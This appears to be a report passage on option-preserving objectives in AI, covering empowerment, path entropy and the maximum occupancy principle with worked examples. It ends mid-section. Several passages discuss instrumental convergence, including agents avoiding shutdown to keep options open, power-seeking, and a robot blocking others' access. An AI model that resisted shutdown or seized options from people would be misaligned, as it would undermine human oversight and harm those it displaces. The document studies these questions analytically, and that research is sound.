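# Objectives that keep future options open, and the robustness of agents that plan and act

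## States, actions and what counts as an option

An agent keeps its options open when it acts so that it can still reach many different futures. People do this when they hold cash instead of spending it, or put off a decision they could not reverse. Since about 2005, researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and theoretical biology have tried to express this habit mathematically. They score a situation by the futures it leaves available and study agents that try to raise that score. Any such score is an option-preserving objective, whether it is used as a goal, a penalty or a constraint.

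Objectives that keep future options open differ in what they measure. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions could have on what it later observes. POWER measures how well an agent could do, on average, over many possible goals. Some researchers hope that agents with such objectives will be robust, meaning that they will maintain a specified level of performance under specified disturbances. Others study the tendency to preserve options as a danger, since an agent that protects its options has a reason to avoid being switched off. Both views depend on what counts as an option, which requires a formal definition.

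### The decision process

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, the basic model of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, using a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot is the agent, and its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, to go back to base and recharge. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The reward is one for each can and minus three whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

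The model also needs probabilities, which the textbook leaves as symbols. Suppose that a search on a low battery ends safely nine times in ten, and that a safe search brings in two cans on average. The expected reward of searching is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. If waiting brings in one can on average, searching looks better, at least for the next step.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery wears out a little with each charge, the state must include the battery's age as well as whether its charge is "high" or "low". They also count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the robot's own motors. A broken wheel is therefore a change in the robot's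 environment, and it can remove options just as a locked door can.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy for the robot is to search with probability 0.7 and wait with probability 0.3 when the battery is high, and always to recharge when it is low. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually with discounting. The modeller picks a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward on step k by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts as 8.1, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0.5, the same endless rewards add up to only 2. An agent with a low γ therefore gives little weight to distant futures, however many it could reach.

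Sutton and Barto represent the end of a task as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. For an office robot that nobody rescues, a flat battery would be such a state. The robot can lose options permanently only if some move cannot be undone. If it can undo every move, a wrong turn wastes time and perhaps forfeits some reward, but the robot can still reach every state it could reach before.

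An option is a future outcome that an agent could bring about from its current state. Reinforcement-learning researchers also use the word for a learned routine, such as going to the door, that an agent assembles from smaller movements (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*). In this report, keeping options open means keeping outcomes available, such as being in the kitchen, rather than the routine of walking there.

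### An aim, a limit or a means

Keeping options open can enter an agent's design in three places, and arguments go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Keeping options open can be the agent's whole aim. A soda-can robot with this aim would get no reward for collecting cans. It would keep its battery charged because a charged robot can reach more of the building. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate the idea by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Most would also rather be free than imprisoned, and can say so without working through the lives that might follow. Salge and colleagues think these preferences have preparedness in common. Sutton and Barto's version of the cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a pole hinged to its top, rewards the agent for each step the pole stays up. Klyubin, Polani and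 Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, removed that reward and had the cart maximise only empowerment instead.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) goes furthest in this direction. Under its maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to make its future actions and states as varied as it can, and food or other rewards matter only because they let it keep moving. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive only noisy observations and have to form a belief about the state. An agent with no other aim will not go to the state that people want it to reach if that state gives it little control, as Salge and colleagues concede for empowerment.

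The same idea can instead limit how an agent pursues another aim, so that the robot collects cans but is penalized for the futures it destroys on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) makes a proposal of this kind. Designers want a machine to do its job without wrecking other things, but they cannot list in advance everything it might wreck. The proposal therefore compares how reachable various states are now with how reachable they are from a baseline state, and subtracts a penalty for what the agent has put out of reach. In a simplified case, the robot can fetch two cans by forcing a lock, which seals off three rooms for good. At a penalty of 1 per room, forcing the lock scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot leaves it alone. At a penalty of 0.5 per room, forcing the lock scores 0.5, and the robot may well do it. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty,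 because the idea of an option doesn't determine it.

Lastly, an agent may keep its options open without being told to, because doing so helps it reach some other goal. A robot that cares only about cans, and does not yet know which floor they will be on, has reason to keep its battery charged and its way to the lift clear. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists keeping one's options open, alongside survival and resources, among the things that writers such as Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have thought useful for almost any final goal. An option kept for this reason loses its value once the agent learns that its goal doesn't require it. If the robot learns that every can is on the second floor, it no longer has a reason to preserve its access to the ninth, whereas a robot that values options for their own sake still would.

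How strongly an agent would pursue options as a means is a separate matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The distinction seems right. Mathematicians can sometimes prove the first claim, since it concerns the structure of decision problems, but the second depends on what else the agent values, which theorems about that structure cannot establish.

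### Whose options

The options discussed so far have been the robot's own. Klyubin and colleagues build this into their measure, which counts only the influence that the agent can detect with its own sensors, not influence that only another agent or an all-knowing observer would detect. But a robot that parks in the only lift can still reach every floor while preventing everyone else from doing so. A designer who asks a machine to keep options open has to specify whether that means the machine's options or those of the people around it.

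The interests of the agent and of others can also coincide. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report a simple form of altruistic behaviour in simulated agents whose only motive is to vary their own future paths. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent that disempowered humans might lose some of its own options because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. However, the simulation shows only that interests can coincide in some environment, and Gallow's argument applies only to an agent for which dealing with people opens more futures than people could block. Thorstad concludes only that wanting to keep one's options open does not by itself amount to a drive to take away humanity's options. This leaves plenty of room for smaller conflicts, such as the one over the lift.

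### Entropy and mutual information

To compare situations one needs to measure how open the future is, and a bare count of outcomes is crude when some are much likelier than others. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, supplied the usual measure. The entropy of a random outcome X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and eight equally likely outcomes have three, because each doubling of the number adds one. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, although it too has two outcomes. A certain outcome has none.

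Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The last term is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once X is known. For example, someone draws one of eight different cards at random, four red and four black, and announces its colour. Before the announcement there are three bits of uncertainty about the card. Afterwards four cards remain possible, which leaves two bits, so the colour carries one bit of information about the card. If the person had announced the result of a coin toss instead, the mutual information between announcement and card would be zero.

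Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of how much "choice" is involved in selecting an event, or how uncertain we are of the outcome. The two are much the same for a telephone engineer, since the receiver cannot predict a message that the sender picks freely. But they differ for an agent deciding where to go. Eight equally likely outcomes have three bits of entropy whether a person picks among them or an eight-sided die does, so entropy alone cannot distinguish choice from chance. Mutual information between the agent's action and what happens next can distinguish them.

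### Three doors

A small decision problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent can go through one of three doors, which lead to the Hall, the Lottery and the Corridor. From each of these, the agent takes one more action, which puts it in a room.

| Door | Actions behind it | Rooms that can follow | What an action does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 4 | 4 | Each action leads surely to a different room |
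| Lottery | 4 | 8 | Every action leads to one of the eight rooms at random, each with probability 1/8 |
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | The action leads surely to the one room |

No two doors lead to the same room, so there are thirteen rooms in all. Each room is an absorbing state, so an agent that enters one stays there. The MDP has seventeen states: the starting point, the three places behind the doors, and the thirteen rooms. The rooms have no reward unless someone adds one.

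If every available action counts as an option, the Hall and the Lottery tie for the most, with four each. Klyubin and colleagues start from a similar count, which they call mobility, and note that it works very well as a rule of thumb in board games such as Othello. They then turn to outcomes that the agent can cause and perceive. The Lottery gives a good reason to do the same, because its four buttons are wired to the same die and so hardly count as four options.

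If an option is any room that might follow, the Lottery has eight options and the Hall has four. But the agent chooses among rooms only in the Hall, because the odds in the Lottery are the same whichever button it presses. Perhaps only the rooms that the agent can be sure of reaching should count, which gives the Hall four, the Corridor one and the Lottery none. This ranks the Corridor above the Lottery, which is strange because the agent has nothing to decide in the Corridor. Defining an option as an outcome that the agent "could bring about" does not settle how to count, because it leaves open whether an agent brings about a room that it had one chance in eight of reaching.

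Counting rooms also assumes that somebody has divided the world into rooms sensibly. A modeller could describe the Corridor's single room as twenty states, one for each square of floor where the agent might end up, and the Corridor would then seem to offer the most options of the three doors. Thorstad raises a version of this problem with an example he calls Dreamland. He takes a model in which shutdown is a single state with no exit, and replaces that state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, each standing for something harmless such as counting sheep. Dreamland now has more available futures than the rest of the model, although little of importance has changed. For the three doors, we can only stipulate that the thirteen rooms differ in ways that matter and that each counts once.

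Even then the ranking can depend on the agent's goal. If there is a prize in one of the Lottery's eight rooms, the Lottery is the best door, although it leads to the prize only one time in eight, because the other two doors never lead to it. If the prize is in one of the Hall's rooms, the Hall is best. Tarsney, who works with decision trees that separate choice nodes from chance nodes, observes that most choices are like this, with each option closing off something that another would have left open. He concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's alternatives by the power they confer without knowing something about its goals. Ranking the three doors without specifying a prize requires a trade-off between control and variety, and the published measures do not all make the same trade-off.

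## Empowerment: how many futures an agent can choose between

Mutual information can distinguish choice from chance, but it depends on how an agent behaves. If an agent in the Hall always takes the first action, the mutual information between its action and its room is zero, even though three other rooms were available. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information the agent could achieve under any way of choosing its actions. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, treating everything between an agent's actions and its sensors as a communication channel.

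### The capacity of a channel

A channel turns an input X into an output Y with fixed probabilities p(y|x). The sender can't change those probabilities but can decide how often to use each input. The capacity of the channel is the most mutual information that any such decision can produce:

C = max I(X;Y), taking the maximum over p(x).

For n-step empowerment, the input is a sequence of n actions and the output is the reading of the agent's sensors after the last one. From a state s,

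Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where Sₙ is that final reading and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences.

An agent that seeks empowerment uses the distribution that achieves the maximum only to measure a state, and does not draw its actions from it. Salge and colleagues explain that such an agent usually looks one step ahead, works out the average empowerment of the states each action might lead to, and takes the action with the highest average. In measuring empowerment, they count only effects that the actions cause. If a sailor shortens sail whenever the barometer falls, shortening sail will predict storms, but it gives the sailor no control over the weather.

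The formula becomes much simpler when each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome. Knowing the sequence then leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Sₙ|A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(Sₙ). With k reachable outcomes, the maximum entropy is log₂ k, reached when all of them are equally likely. The agent can always achieve this by dividing probability equally among the outcomes, however many sequences lead to each. So empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that this also holds when the modeller groups outcomes and counts only the distinctions that matter.

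Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure in a maze of ten by ten squares. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, which gives 3,125 sequences of five actions. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst square, where the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it could reach about 46.

### Scoring the doors

Behind the Hall door, four actions lead to four different rooms, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The Corridor leads to one room, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. In the Lottery, the final room has three bits of entropy, and knowing which button the agent pressed doesn't reduce that entropy. The mutual information is 3 − 3 = 0 whatever probabilities the agent gives the buttons, so the Lottery's empowerment is also 0.

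An empowerment-seeking agent therefore chooses the Hall, and is indifferent between the Lottery, which has eight rooms, and the Corridor, which has one. Measures based on entropy, such as the maximum occupancy principle, give those two doors different values.

The Lottery is an extreme case, but smaller amounts of noise also reduce empowerment a lot. Suppose that each action in the Hall leads to the intended room seven times in ten, and to each of the other three rooms one time in ten. About 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the resulting room remain once the action is known, so empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.64. This is equivalent to having about one and a half perfectly reliable choices, even though the agent can still reach all four rooms and usually gets the one it wants.

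We can also calculate empowerment at the starting point, before the agent picks a door. In two steps it can reach any of the four Hall rooms, the Corridor's room, or somewhere in the Lottery. The Lottery counts as one option because the agent cannot choose among its eight rooms, but an observer who finds it in any of them can tell which door it took. That makes six distinguishable results, so empowerment is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

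### How to compute it

For small problems with noise, the standard method for computing empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then compares the outcomes of each sequence with the average over all sequences, weighted by their probabilities. It raises the probability of the sequences whose outcomes differ most from that average, and repeats these steps until the empowerment estimate stops changing.

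For example, suppose an agent has three actions. The first leads to a garden and the other two lead to a kitchen. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, it ends up in the kitchen two times in three, and the estimated empowerment is 0.92 bits. The first update raises the probability of the garden action to one half and lowers the other two to one quarter each. This makes the two places equally likely and raises the estimate to the correct value, 1 bit.

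This method loses only a little precision at the end, but it requires the full table of probabilities and has to go through every sequence of actions. With twelve actions and fifteen steps, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences.

One remedy for deterministic worlds is to try a random sample of action sequences and count the different outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, calculated how much this misses. If 91% of sequences lead to one outcome and 1% lead to each of nine others, a hundred random sequences will find fewer than seven of the ten outcomes on average, so the estimate is about 2.7 bits instead of the true 3.3. Salge and colleagues point out that this error can be useful, because it favours outcomes that the agent can reach in many ways, and one blocked path is less likely to cut those off.

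Without noise, empowerment is infinite for continuous quantities such as the angle of a joint, because a real number can carry unlimited information in its decimal places. Dividing the range into bins makes empowerment finite but can create artificial differences between states. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent on a line moves 0.2 at a time and the modeller rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent seems more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0 only because 1.5 lies on a boundary between bins.

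A faster approach is to assume that the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise, and to limit the average power P of the actions. Standard matrix methods then split the problem into independent channels with gains g₁, g₂ and so on, and

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), with the Pᵢ adding up to at most P.

The water-filling algorithm finds the best split. It adds power to the channel with the highest gain until the return on more power falls to that of the next channel, then divides any further power between the two.

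The agent's preference between states can depend heavily on P, which the modeller has to choose. Compare a state with gains of 4 and 1 to a state with two gains of 2.5. At P = 0.5 the first state has 0.79 bits and the second has 0.70, so the agent prefers the first. At P = 2.75 the first has 2.00 bits and the second has 2.15, so it prefers the second. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it, but with a strong enough motor it could leave the pendulum hanging, since it could reach everything from there. The linear assumption also blurs sudden gains in control, such as when an agent gets close enough to push a box.

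Large problems, in which the agent sees only images or has no model of its world, call for a variational bound. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, have an agent pick a routine Ω at random, follow it, and stop in some final state. A second network, q, looks at where the agent started and stopped and guesses which routine it used. The agent's reward is

log q(Ω | start, end) − log p(Ω).

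With 30 equally likely routines, a confident correct guess earns almost log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. The network q can guess well only if different routines end in different places, so the agent learns routines that do. The average reward cannot exceed the true mutual information, but it can be much lower if q predicts poorly. An agent comparing two states may then prefer one simply because q is better trained there.

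Gregor and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. When their agent reached a new place, q had not yet learned to recognise it, so the reward was low and the agent learned to stay away. Their first algorithm also failed when they replaced simple linear functions with neural networks, unless they froze the reward for a while as the policy learned. A second algorithm, in which q predicted individual actions instead of whole routines, did better. In one test the agent could change the values of two handwritten digits, but the environment picked the image of each digit at random. There were 60,000² possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of values. The agent's estimated empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states, which shows that it had learned to ignore almost all the variety it could not control.

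### Fixed plans and feedback

In the definition above, the agent commits to all n actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent observes its current state before choosing each action.

An agent's empowerment can depend on whether it can observe its situation before choosing an action. Suppose a lift takes the agent to one of two floors at random. On the first floor, the left-hand door leads to the kitchen and the right-hand door to the garden, and on the second floor they are reversed. An agent that must choose its door before it enters the lift reaches the kitchen half the time whatever it chooses, so its empowerment is zero. If the agent can see the floor number before choosing, it can reliably reach either the kitchen or the garden, so its empowerment is one bit.

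Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. In a deterministic world it makes none, because an agent that knows the dynamics can predict everything it would see. Gregor and colleagues built a noisy grid where it makes a great difference. A narrow corridor opens into a square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent back to the far corner of the corridor, where it is likely to be stuck for a long time. A safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it is, so an agent that doesn't observe its surroundings soon loses track of which colour it is on.

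Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for sequences of one to six actions. The square scored badly, and worse as the sequences got longer. The corridor scored highest, so an agent guided by this measure would stay there. But an agent that uses feedback can cross the square safely, and the number of places it can reach grows with the horizon.

They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents in ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The last two columns show roughly how many states each agent could reliably reach.

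| Grid | Width | Steps | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These are estimates from trained networks, so some of the gap may come from how well each agent learned. But the chessboard values are exact, and they show that the open-loop measure can rank states in the wrong order. The closed-loop version is the better definition for agents that act in noisy surroundings and can see what they are doing.

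However, there are far more ways of reacting to observations than there are fixed sequences, so in practice the agent has to learn a set of routines. Its score then covers only what it has learned to do. Gregor and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that a possibility is useless to an agent that cannot learn to exploit it. They add that the agent should head for states where it expects the most control after learning, which is harder to estimate than the control it has now.

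### Horizon, sensors and beliefs

The modeller also has to choose the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent looks. In a maze, one-step empowerment depends only on the adjacent walls, so a tiny cell with walls one step away can score the same as an open field. With a hundred steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so all squares score the same. A useful horizon lies in between and depends on the size of the maze. The agent can't take account of anything beyond the horizon, such as a cliff or a useful tool.

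The choice of sensors can change how states rank by empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box but not see it, every square had the same empowerment. When it could also see the box, squares near the box scored higher, because two paths to the same square might leave the box in different places. When the box was fixed, squares near it scored lower because it got in the agent's way, and seeing it made no difference.

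The definition of empowerment gives an agent no reason to favor the parts of the world that people care about. Csaky shows that for any number of bits, there is a problem in which the agent gets all its empowerment from a distraction, such as a panel of switches connected to nothing important, and never learns the hidden fact that its task depends on. A designer can prevent this by leaving the switches out of the sensor reading, but must then know what matters, which weakens the claim that empowerment is independent of any task.

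Finally, empowerment depends on the agent's model of the world. An agent can compute only the empowerment it believes it has. If it thinks a locked door is open, it will count rooms it cannot enter. It can also easily underestimate its empowerment. On an endless grid, an agent that knows its coordinates has two bits of empowerment from four possible moves. If its sensors report only coordinates and it doesn't know where it started, it cannot connect any move with any reading, and its empowerment is zero. Better knowledge of the starting state can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

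Salge and colleagues raise a related problem about learning. An agent predicts outcomes poorly in a region it has not explored, and the empowerment calculation treats this uncertainty as noise. The agent will therefore avoid the region, even if a little practice would give it a great deal of control there. They suggest that an agent might explore if its model included the effects of its own learning, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

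Some researchers want to measure the empowerment an agent believes it has, for its own sake. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to the observations it anticipates, and propose using it to distinguish systems with more agency from systems with less. This seems reasonable for studying how an agent sees its situation, but it would be a poor safety measure because an overconfident agent would get a high score.

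### Bridges and lava

In the best-known demonstrations of empowerment, from 2014, Salge and colleagues put agents in a three-dimensional block world modelled on *Minecraft*. Each agent had twelve actions for moving and for picking up, placing or destroying blocks. Before each action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of fifteen actions from each state it could reach next, counted the different locations where they ended, and chose the state that led to the most.

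The first experiment tested the same controller in three different bodies. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent cleared blocks out of its way. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because any hole it dug would have trapped it.

That third agent's score shows a flaw in the measure. It included all the places the agent could reach by digging down, although the agent never went there and could not have come back if it had. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only the states from which the agent could return.

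In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world in two and killed any agent next to it. The agent typically picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It compared only the states one move away and had no goal of crossing, but each step towards building the bridge happened to increase the number of places it could reach.

In the third experiment, the lava spread. Most often the agent put down a block and stood on it as the lava surrounded it. Sometimes it dug a shelter and sealed the roof, or held the lava back with a dam and a trench. In about 50 trials, no agent died. Nobody had told the agents to avoid death, but a dead agent's moves have no effect, so it can reach only one location and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

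These results are striking for so simple a rule, but the conditions were very favourable. The world was deterministic, and the agents had a perfect model of it, including how lava spreads and what it does. An agent that had to learn these facts by experience might have died in the process. Salge and colleagues accept that an ordinary learning agent with a large penalty for touching lava would avoid it too. But they claim that empowerment, a single rule, produced the staircases, the bridge and the shelters without a separate reward for each.

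### Empowerment as preparation for later tasks

If a highly empowered agent is prepared for many tasks, it should learn new ones faster. Schneider, Krug and colleagues tested this in a small grid in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025). They computed the empowerment of every square, trained an agent with those values as its only reward, and then fine-tuned it to reach particular goals.

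To avoid choosing a single horizon, they added up the empowerment for every horizon to the end of the episode, giving longer horizons less weight. With their discount factor of 0.95, eleven-step empowerment counts about 0.6 times as much as one-step empowerment. When long-horizon empowerment is the same for every square, adding it doesn't change how the squares rank, so the shorter horizons determine the ranking.

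For two of the learning methods, they fine-tuned the agents on every possible goal square, which took 835 runs per method. With REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when good results follow them, the pre-trained agents learned from less data than agents that started from scratch. Short and long single horizons helped less than intermediate ones, and the discounted sum did well without tuning. The advantage was smaller for an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future reward. Pre-training did not clearly improve PPO, a more refined and widely used relative of the actor-critic method, but it somewhat improved DQN, which learns the value of each action.

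Schneider and colleagues suspect that empowerment stabilizes noisy learning, and so adds little to methods that are already stable. Their experiment can't show whether this is right, because the task changed along with the method. The REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received their position as a simple code and trained on one goal at a time, whereas the PPO and DQN agents worked from images with goals that changed at random. The reported gains are also relative to no pre-training, so another kind of pre-training in the same grid might have helped as much.

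Schneider and colleagues also pre-trained agents on the distribution that achieves the maximum in the definition of empowerment, which spreads an agent evenly over the outcomes it can reach. In this grid at least, these agents learned faster than agents with no pre-training but more slowly than those pre-trained to move to highly empowered squares.

### Several agents at once

When agents share a world, each one's actions disturb the others. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a set of telephone lines with crosstalk, where an agent's own actions are the signal on its line and everyone else's actions are noise. The agents take turns using water-filling to find their best responses to the others, until no agent can do better by changing only its own action distribution. To choose a move, each agent then goes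 in the direction that increases its own empowerment, assuming that the others do nothing for the moment.

The smallest system Shah and colleagues study has two pendulums with an elastic cord between the tips. Each agent turns its own hinge and senses its own angle, with a horizon of 1.3 seconds. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and held the other down. When the motors were about equal, both pendulums could stand upright together, though each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have. Shah and colleagues then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum reached the top over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not have done so if each agent had maximised only its own empowerment.

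The larger system is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. With only this tendency, the flock soon flew in one direction, and average empowerment fell because no agent could easily turn against the others. When every agent also steered to raise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions instead of aligning, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

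Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner had found nearly the opposite in 2019. Their agents maximised the number of different views they might have in future, which is close to empowerment, and formed a single cohesive flock. Shah and colleagues point to the agents' sensors as an important difference. An agent that senses only its own heading gains from being free to turn, while one that senses its neighbours needs neighbours in view. Knowing only that agents keep their options open is therefore not enough to predict even whether a group will stay together.

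Shah and colleagues also ran a flock of 100 in which one agent pursued its own empowerment and the other 99 pursued that agent's empowerment as well. The favoured agent gained empowerment and flew against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom to turn.

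## Path entropy: how varied an agent's future can be

The Lottery has zero empowerment because the agent cannot control which of the eight rooms it gets. Other researchers measure path entropy, which counts variety whether or not the agent controls it. Path entropy is the entropy of the agent's whole future path. A path is the sequence of states the agent passes through and, in some versions, the actions it takes.

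### A force towards varied futures

Some ordinary forces come from entropy. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more crumpled shapes than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied the same reasoning to the future. Instead of the shapes a system could have now, they considered the paths it could follow from its present state x₀ over a fixed period. The path entropy is

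S(x₀) = −Σ p(path | x₀) log p(path | x₀),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous motion. The force is the slope of S at x₀, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. It pushes the system in whichever direction path entropy rises fastest.

Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes if the period is zero, if the system behaves the same way everywhere, or if nothing is random. Their simulations therefore include a heat bath, which gives the moving parts small random kicks at short intervals. The force is then an average over the possible directions of the first kick, each weighted by the diversity of the long paths it makes reachable.

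In the simplest demonstration, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a box. In another, it acted on a cart with a pole hanging from it, and the cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. A third simulation copied tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc lay in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the one inside. In a fourth simulation, two discs in separate compartments pushed down together on both ends of a string, which brought an object within their reach.

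Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that such forces might be the basis of a universal model of adaptive behaviour. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) reported that the equation could lead to new insights in fields as different as finance and robotics. Canessa (2013) objected in a *Comment* on the paper that he had published its main relations about a decade earlier. That objection concerns credit, and a more serious one is that the force may not exist.

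### Kappen's objection

Suppose a coin toss each second decides whether a cart is pushed left or right. After ten seconds, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of pushes. If each sequence produces a different path, there are also 1,024 equally likely paths, and the path entropy is ten bits. The entropy is the same whether the pole is upright or hanging down, so it does not increase in any direction and produces no force.

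Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, proves this for the kind of system that Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated. In each time step, the state changes by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(xₜ) + noise,

where f contains all the predictable influences, such as gravity. The next state depends only on the present one, so the path entropy is a sum over time steps. Each term is the uncertainty about the next state, averaged over the states the system might have reached by then. If the noise is Gaussian with variance v, that uncertainty is ½ log₂(2πev) bits. The function f moves the centre of the bell curve but doesn't affect its width, so it drops out. If v is also the same in every state, then n steps contribute n × ½ log₂(2πev) bits from any starting point. With v = 1, that is about 20.5 bits for ten steps. The slope of a constant is zero, and so is the force.

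*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) shows that when the size of random fluctuations does not depend on the state, their size determines the entropy of the paths.

A particle in the corner of a box need not have lower path entropy than one in the centre, even though it can end up in a narrower range of places. Path entropy counts different paths separately even when they end in the same place.

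Kappen considers whether path entropy could still produce a force. Walls that absorbed particles could make path entropy depend on position, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. He also notes that the simulated particles bounced off the walls elastically, which does not affect the entropy. Another option he considers is shrinking the time step to zero. The path entropy then diverges, so it has to be measured relative to a reference motion. This relative entropy depends on the starting state and might provide a force, but the 2013 paper doesn't specify a reference motion.

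The last possibility is that part of the system is hidden. The visible part then lacks the Markov property, so the path entropy no longer splits into a sum over steps. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the particle in the box or the balanced pole. Even this partial explanation looks doubtful, because Wissner-Gross and Freer describe path diversity as covering all of the system's moving parts.

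They do not seem to have published a reply. If Kappen is right, their program must have computed something other than the entropy they defined, since the simulated cart did swing its pole up. The demonstrations are therefore poor evidence that path entropy produces intelligent behaviour.

The objection does not apply to discrete problems in which some states offer more choices than others. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Mann and Garnett (2014) imagine eight animals choosing between two doors, one leading to four further options and the other to one. The animals don't know which door is which. Mann and Garnett assign each animal at random to one of the five final options and average over the two possible layouts. All eight animals then choose the same door about 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) also uses the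 measure on discrete states, in a model of a poverty trap, but only to describe how many pathways remain open. It calls the claim that intelligent agents follow entropic forces controversial.

### The maximum occupancy principle

The maximum occupancy principle, or MOP, also works with discrete choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define it for Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives on each step

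−α log₂ π(a|s) − β log₂ p(s′|s,a).

Here π(a|s) is the probability with which the agent's policy picks the action it took, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of the state that followed. The agent therefore gains more from unlikely actions and unlikely results. The action weight α is positive and the state weight β is zero or more. Averaging turns these gains into entropies, so the value of a state under a given policy is

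V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)].

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use natural logarithms, but this changes only the unit.

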